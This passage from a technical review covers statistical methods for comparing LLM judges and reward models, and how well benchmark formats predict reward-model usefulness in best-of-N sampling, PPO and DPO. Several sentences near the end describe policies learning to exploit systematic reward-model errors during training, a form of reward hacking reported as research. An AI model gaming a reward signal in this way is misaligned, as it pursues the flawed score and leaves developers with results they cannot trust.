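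On three benchmarks with related questions, Miller found clustered standard errors 1.1, 1.9 and 3.1 times as large as the ordinary ones. Clustering can also lower the standard error. On RM-Bench, a judge that always prefers elaborate style gets all three easy comparisons right and all three hard ones wrong for every prompt, so its average varies less between prompts than it would if the judge guessed independently on each comparison.

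### Two judges on the same items

The standard error of a difference between two unrelated scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores. Judges tested on the same items usually find many of the same items hard, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. A paired test removes this shared variation by using only the items on which exactly one judge is right.

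Suppose judge A scores 70% and judge B scores 66% on 350 pairs. The same scores can come from quite different results:

| Result | Judges that mostly agree | Judges that often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 223 | 193 |
| Only A right | 22 | 52 |
| Only B right | 8 | 38 |
| Both wrong | 97 | 67 |
| Standard error of the 4-point gap | 1.6 points | 2.7 points |
| Chance of a gap this large if the judges are equally good | 1.6% | 17% |

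The unpaired formula gives a standard error of 3.5 points in both cases and shows no clear difference between the judges. The last row uses McNemar's test, which *C2-Faith* (2026) applies to judges. The test looks only at items that one judge gets right and the other gets wrong. If the judges are equally good, either one is equally likely to be right on each of these items. A split of 22 to 8 in A's favor is therefore strong evidence that A is better, while a split of 52 to 38 is weak evidence.

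Published totals can sometimes show that a gap is too small to be significant. If judge A is right on g more items than judge B, the usual version of McNemar's test finds the gap significant at the 5% level only when the number of items that exactly one judge got right is at most g²/3.84. On JudgeBench, Skywork's 27B reward model got seven more pairs right than its 8B model. That lead would be significant only if exactly one of the models was right on about a dozen pairs or fewer. Such close agreement is unlikely for different models on 350 hard pairs.

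Clustered results need a paired bootstrap, which draws the same prompts for both judges each time. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares judges this way.

A ranking involves many such tests. The 21 judges in Norman and colleagues' study form 210 pairs, and if all the judges were equally good, about ten would still appear different at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each gap must reach about 3.7 standard errors instead of 1.96. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) extends Miller's paired method to any number of models and argues that claims about rankings need both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons.

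Paired tests require item-level results, which most leaderboards don't show. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank* publishes them for 270 benchmarks. Its data for the benchmark by Malik and colleagues cover 1,824 items and 188 systems but come without an analysis. They would allow a paired test between any two of the systems and could also help find bad labels. An item that the best judges usually get wrong and weaker judges get right is worth checking by hand.

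### Does a lower chance level separate judges better?

One way to test the claim by Malik and colleagues that a lower chance level gives more headroom is to calculate how many items are needed to tell two judges apart. Miller's formula for that number, simplified for two judges whose errors are unrelated, is

items needed = 7.85 · (V_A + V_B) / gap²

V_A and V_B are the variances of the two judges' credit per item, and the gap is the difference between their expected scores. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level.

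Suppose two judges in the signal-detection model have d = 1 and d = 1.2. For the two-order rules, assume that the weaker judge flips on 20% of pairs. With the same amount of noise between orders, the stronger one flips on about 18%.

| Scoring rule | Expected scores | Items needed | Responses read by each judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in one order | 76.0% and 80.2% | 1,540 | 3,080 |
| Pairs in both orders, both verdicts must be right | 66.0% and 71.3% | 1,210 | 4,850 |
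| Pairs in both orders, average of the two results | 76.0% and 80.2% | 1,110 | 4,460 |
| Best of four | 55.2% and 61.4% | 980 | 3,910 |
| The same sets of four, scored as three pairs each | 76.0% and 80.2% | 820 | 3,290 |

Best-of-four scoring needs 36% fewer items than pairs, so the claim is right in that sense, but each judge has to read 27% more responses. The lower chance level doesn't explain the reduction in items, because scoring the same sets as three pairs raises the chance level back to 50% and needs even fewer items. Scoring them as pairs uses more of the information in each set, whereas best-of-four gives no credit to a judge that ranks the correct response second, the same as one that ranks it last.

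Similarly, most of the gain from the two-order rules comes from asking twice. Requiring both verdicts to be right is slightly less efficient than averaging them.

The advantage of best-of-four over pairs is smallest near chance, which is where Malik and colleagues expect four responses to make scores more robust. Showing that a very weak judge is better than guessing takes only about 10% fewer items with best-of-four, and the judge reads about 80% more responses. Distinguishing two close judges with around 92% accuracy on pairs takes about half as many items with best-of-four and roughly the same amount of reading. These figures depend on the signal-detection model, and all would fall if the judges' errors were positively correlated.

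Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new evaluation, based on an example with a three-point gap. Existing benchmarks are small by this standard. If two judges' results have a correlation of 0.5, JudgeBench's 350 pairs can reliably detect a gap of about seven points between judges that score around 70%. Under the same assumption, the 160 Precise Instruction Following prompts can reliably detect a gap of about 11 points between judges that score around 40%.

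### The best of many guessers

A chance level is the expected score of a single guesser, but researchers often test many judges, prompts or settings and highlight the best result. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) proposes comparing the best of t results with the best of t independent guessers. If F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k items right, the probability that the best of t guessers gets at most k right is F(k)ᵗ. The expected best score, calculated from this distribution, is 57.5% for ten guessers on 100 two-way questions.

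The approximate expected best scores on the judge benchmarks are:

| Guessers tried | JudgeBench, 350 pairs, one order | JudgeBench, 42 coding pairs, one order | Precise Instruction Following, 160 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 54% | 62% | 30% |
| 100 | 57% | 69% | 34% |

GRM-Gemma-2B was the only one of the five reward models to score above 50% on JudgeBench's coding pairs, getting 23 of 42 right (54.76%). If five models guessed independently at random, the best of them would do at least that well 86% of the time.

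Yauney and Mimno tested six language models on 16 tasks, trying up to 200 choices of worked examples in the prompt. The best choice beat the ordinary chance level in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255 it didn't beat the score expected from the best of an equal number of random guessers. This baseline may be too strict for variations of a single prompt, because their results are usually correlated, which leaves fewer independent chances of a high score by luck.

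Developers can avoid the problem by choosing a prompt on one set of items and testing it once on another. The ordinary chance level then applies to the second score. The same precaution helps when choosing a judge from a leaderboard, because the top score is more likely than the others to have been raised by luck, and the top judge's lead will tend to shrink on new items.

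## Which format best predicts how useful a reward model will be?

Benchmark scores predict fairly well how good a reward model will be at choosing among sampled responses, but they predict much less reliably how well it will work as the source of reward in training. One reward model can outscore another on a benchmark by far more than chance would explain and still be worse for a particular use. So far there is little evidence that choosing among four responses predicts performance in either use better than choosing between two.

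### Choosing among sampled responses

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models using best-of-N sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Tulu 3 8B trained only on example answers, wrote 16 responses to each prompt in seven evaluations covering mathematics, coding, factual recall, exact instructions, mixed reasoning and open-ended chat. Each reward model then picked the response it rated highest for every prompt, and the researchers scored the picks as if they were a chatbot's answers. The reward models' average results correlated at 0.87 with their total scores on RewardBench 2.

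The Factuality domain best predicted the results, and Math predicted results in mathematics and coding well. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the seven evaluations not testing those skills directly.

They deliberately chose a fairly weak generator. When they tried stronger ones, more of the 16 responses were correct, so the choice of reward model mattered less and even the evaluations stopped correlating with each other. The benchmark is therefore likely to be less predictive than the 0.87 correlation suggests for a developer who samples from a strong model on easy prompts.

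The 0.87 involves only one benchmark, so it also doesn't show that four responses are better than two. Malik and colleagues ran 17 reward models on five benchmarks and published best-of-N results for the same models, which allows a rough comparison. The correlations below come from those scores, with and without the three models trained on swapped labels.

| Benchmark | Format | Correlation with best-of-N, all 17 | Without the three bad models |
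|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Mostly one among four | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| RM-Bench | Pairs, with style varied | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| PPE, correctness | Pairs | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| PPE, human preference | Pairs | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| RewardBench | Pairs | 0.95 | 0.43 |

RewardBench 2 has the lowest correlation across all 17 reward models and the second-lowest across the remaining 14. This is weak evidence against its format, because with 14 reward models, a 95% interval around a correlation of 0.65 runs from about 0.18 to 0.88, which includes every other figure in the last column.

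Content probably explains part of the difference. Two of the 14 reward models were trained only on Skywork's preference data, which helps most with Focus and Safety. One of them scores 93.7% on Focus but only 62.9% on Factuality. Both models do well on RewardBench 2 overall but poorly in best-of-N sampling, which depends more on facts and reasoning. RM-Bench and the correctness part of PPE also have an advantage because they take some of their prompts from the tests Malik and colleagues used to measure the results, or from closely related ones.

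### Supplying the reward in training

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an RLHF algorithm that adjusts the policy in small steps towards responses that score better than expected. Malik and colleagues used it to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with each of the 17 reward models. They averaged each trained policy's scores over nine evaluations, on which the starting policy averaged 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | Score on RewardBench 2 | Policy's score after PPO |
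|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu lineage, trained at least partly on Tulu's preference data | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu lineage, trained only on Skywork's preference data | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu lineage, trained on swapped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 |

In the first row, the reward models' benchmark scores span almost 19 points, but the scores of the policies trained with them span only 1.2 points. The reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score of the nine produced the best policy. Within this group, a higher RewardBench 2 score made no visible difference above about 50%.

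The researchers report the best intermediate version of each policy over several training settings. A careful developer would want to keep that version, but reporting it may make the results look more alike. If a reward model improved the policy for a while and then ruined it, the results wouldn't show the later damage.

The three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct have the highest benchmark scores and some of the worst training results. One of them scored 72.6% but improved the policy by only 0.4 points, while a reward model trained on partly swapped labels scored 41.4% and produced a 2.3-point gain. Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and the policy should share a lineage, meaning they descend from the same series of trained models. The lineages here are closely related, because Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both started from the Llama 3.1 8B base model.

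It isn't clear what went wrong. These three reward models were the best of the 17 at picking from the 16 sampled responses, which were generated by the same Tulu model. So they could rank the policy's responses well at the start of training. They may have become less accurate as the policy changed, or their scores may have been too close together to guide it.

The lineage effect may also be narrower than it looks. Every run started from the same Tulu policy, so the results can't show whether the three Llama-based reward models were mismatched with that policy or are generally worse for training. Training a Llama policy with both groups of reward models would help distinguish these explanations, since a true lineage effect should then favour the Llama group.

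The effect is large enough to reverse the usual correlations. Among the 14 reward models without swapped labels, scores after PPO correlate at −0.72 with both RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, and at −0.81 with the first RewardBench. A developer who chose from this group by benchmark score alone, in any of these formats, would tend to pick a reward model that gives worse results after PPO.

### The evidence for RM-Bench

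Liu and colleagues also tested whether RM-Bench scores predict the results of PPO. They used four existing reward models, each trained on about 60,000 preferences from a different dataset, and the policy trained with each model. They report a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) between RM-Bench scores and policy results in mathematics, coding and safety, compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for the first RewardBench. A p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least this strong if no true correlation existed.

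Both p-values are consistent with 12 data points, presumably four reward models in three domains. These points probably aren't independent, because each reward model contributes three of them. Even if they were, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from about −0.03 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and from −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench. With only four independent points, a correlation of 0.55 would have a p-value of 0.45.

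Liu and colleagues also chose which accuracy to use in each domain. They used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety, but normal accuracy for coding because, they say, models usually write code in a consistent style. With so few reward models, different choices could have changed the result.

In a second test, Liu and colleagues measured how much the same four policies depended on style, using the change in each one's chat benchmark score once the benchmark corrected for length and formatting. Reward models with higher hard accuracy in Chat produced policies that depended less on style. Hard accuracy should predict this, but the four values were 12.6%, 15.9%, 20.2% and 52.8%, so the trend comes largely from one reward model.

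Together, these tests give some reason to expect that RM-Bench helps predict training results, but they are far too small to show that it predicts them better than RewardBench.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues measured usefulness by asking people to compare language models trained with different reward models. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they paired the response that each of nine reward models scored highest with a rejected response picked at random from the 16. They used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs, then put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, where users compared them without knowing which was which.

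The middle column shows pairwise accuracy on PPE's correctness data. The Arena scores have 95% intervals of about 10 points in either direction.

| Reward model used for training | Accuracy on PPE's correctness pairs | Arena score of the trained chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
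| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| None (the original Llama) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

Frick and colleagues had picked nine popular reward models that did well on the first RewardBench, but four of them produced chatbots that scored slightly below the original. Among these nine models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena results.

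Pairwise accuracy on PPE's human-preference data was the best predictor. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77, which rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weaker prompt categories instead of its average. They suggest that a policy in training can exploit a weakness in any one category. Measures of how well a reward model ranked 20 chatbots overall had almost no correlation with the results. Errors on individual responses can cancel out in such a ranking, but training uses the individual judgments.

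Agreement with Chatbot Arena votes unsurprisingly predicts later Arena votes. A developer who cares about correct mathematics would need a different test of success. When the researchers corrected the Arena scores for style, the human-preference measures predicted them slightly less well, and the correctness measures did as well as before.

The correlation of 0.77 is also very uncertain because it is based on only nine reward models, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. The average pairwise accuracies in the table have a correlation of 0.60 with the Arena scores, but this falls to 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures and domains, so the highest correlation they found is probably an overestimate.

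The results don't support a lineage effect in DPO. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B descends from the model that Frick and colleagues trained, yet it didn't improve the chatbot, while a reward model from the InternLM2 family did. However, their method is less demanding than PPO in one respect, because the reward model only had to score responses from the original Llama, not what the policy wrote as training changed it.

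### The same responses in different formats

Testing whether the format itself matters requires scoring the same reward models on the same responses in several ways and comparing each score with the results of using the models. The correctness part of PPE allows this because its pairs and best-of-K curves come from the same responses. Pairwise accuracy and the area under the curve predicted the Arena results better than the three best-of-K measures did. Frick and colleagues suggest that the best-of-K measures might be more informative for training methods that are more likely to exploit the reward model's errors.

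Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made a more controlled comparison in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, swapping a different share of the training labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the reference, treating its scores as the truth and the other nine models as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations. This required no human judges, because the reference model can score any response.

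For each combination, they used the imperfect reward model for best-of-N sampling or PPO and measured what it cost. Their measure is

share of the gain kept = (result with the imperfect reward model − starting result) / (result with the reference − starting result)

The reference reward model scores all the results. A share of 1 means the imperfect reward model did as well as the reference. Wen and colleagues treat the share as an estimate of regret, the loss from optimising the wrong reward, so a low share means high regret.

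They then scored the imperfect reward models on the same prompts in several ways. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the share of the gain kept.

| Score | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one pair per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Pairwise accuracy with five responses per prompt | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Mean reciprocal rank with five responses | 0.650 | 0.675 |
| Best-of-five, using the reference's scores | 0.666 | 0.670 |

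Comparing five responses predicts a reward model's usefulness slightly better than comparing two, but with five, the choice of scoring rule makes little difference. The gain over single pairs is 0.02 to 0.03, which is smaller than the variation of about 0.04 between repeated draws of pairs.

These results support using more than two responses per prompt, as RewardMATH does. They don't show that a reward model should get credit only when it scores the correct response above all the others, since averaging over pairs worked about as well.

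More responses per prompt also take more work to label. Wen and colleagues found that, for a fixed total number of responses, several responses to fewer prompts generally predicted better than two responses to more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test grew. When the number of human comparisons was fixed instead, extra responses per prompt helped somewhat for best-of-N sampling but made no significant difference for PPO.

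The choice of prompts mattered much more than the scoring rule. For best-of-N sampling on mathematics, accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with the share of the gain kept, while accuracy on the other categories correlated at only 0.24 to 0.34. For PPO on mathematics, the correlation was only 0.15 even for accuracy on mathematics prompts, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt affects the others.

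The quality of the responses mattered too. For best-of-N sampling, the most informative pairs matched a middling response with a poor one. For PPO, they matched a very good response with a middling one, probably because PPO pushes the policy further and the reward model has to judge better responses. Two benchmarks with the same format could therefore suit different uses.

RankJudge and the 2026 test in which GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs in both formats also separate the effects of format and content, but they measure judges' verdicts, not training results. Part of the difference they found between formats comes from tied ratings, so it applies less to reward models, which rarely give two responses exactly the same score.

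### Can accuracy in any format be enough?

Suppose that a reward model's score is the true quality of a response plus random noise, and that quality and noise are independent and normally distributed. If the reward model's accuracy on random pairs of the policy's responses is a, then best-of-N sampling keeps

share of the gain kept = sin(π(a − ½))

with the angle in radians. The share is 31% at an accuracy of 60%, 71% at 75% and 95% at 90%, whatever the number of samples. In this simple case, pairwise accuracy is all a developer needs to know.

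Wen and colleagues worked out a similar relationship and found that some of their reward models didn't follow it. With one reference reward model, sampling more responses did almost no harm, but with another, the true reward eventually fell for nearly all the imperfect reward models, including some about as accurate as those in the first case. This is probably because real errors are systematic rather than random noise. A reward model that overrates long answers does so repeatedly, and stronger optimisation finds more of the answers it overrates.

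Accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the share of the gain kept in best-of-N sampling and 0.61 with the share kept in PPO. As in the RewardBench 2 experiments, accuracy was informative for both, but more so for sampling.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) raise another objection, which applies even to a reward model that never makes a mistake: training depends on how far apart the scores are, while accuracy depends only on their order. They measure this distance with reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt.

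Take three responses, from worst to best, and two reward models that both use the full range from −1 to 1 across all possible responses:

| | Worst | Middle | Best | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 |
| Second reward model | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 2 of 3 | 0.127 |

The first reward model is perfect for best-of-three sampling, but training with it barely changes the policy because every response earns nearly the same reward. The second ranks the two better responses in the wrong order, but training with it quickly moves the policy away from the worst one.

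Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. Multiplying all the rewards by ten raises the variance a hundredfold without adding information, so a comparison of reward models is fair only if their scores are on the same scale.

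The researchers tested the idea by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with six reward models. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, to supply the "true" reward. One of the six ranked every pair correctly, but the researchers had deliberately made its scores close together.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on pairs from the policy | 66.0% | 0.630 |
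| Trained half on pairs from the policy | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| Trained only on pairs from other models | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 100% | 0.111 |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

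The negative correlation for accuracy depends on that one artificial reward model, and Razin and colleagues note that other selections of reward models can give a different relationship. The comparison also favours reward models that produce fast early gains, because it covers only the start of training. With longer training, the less accurate reward models stopped increasing the true reward sooner, and some could lower it as the policy learned to exploit their errors.

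Reward variance also depends on the policy. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several small language models with four public reward models whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9, and the reward model that worked best differed from one policy to another. The lowest-scoring reward model had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own reward the most, but it didn't produce the highest true reward. Low variance might explain why training with the Llama-based reward models improved the Tulu policy so little, though Malik and colleagues didn't report the variance.

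Malik and colleagues reply that accuracy is a prerequisite for good training but isn't sufficient. Their results fit this view. The reward model with near-chance accuracy left the policy's score almost unchanged, at 54.2, and the one that preferred wrong answers lowered it to 38.0. In theory, "prerequisite" is slightly too strong. Razin and colleagues prove that an almost completely inaccurate reward model can raise the true reward quickly if it scores one good response much higher than everything else, but such a reward model is unlikely to arise by accident.

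In best-of-N sampling, a reward model that ranks every response correctly always picks the best one, however small its margins. For PPO, Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to a model from their own policy's lineage, instead of downloading the reward model itself. Developers can also measure reward variance before training by scoring a few of the policy's responses to each prompt, which requires no labels.
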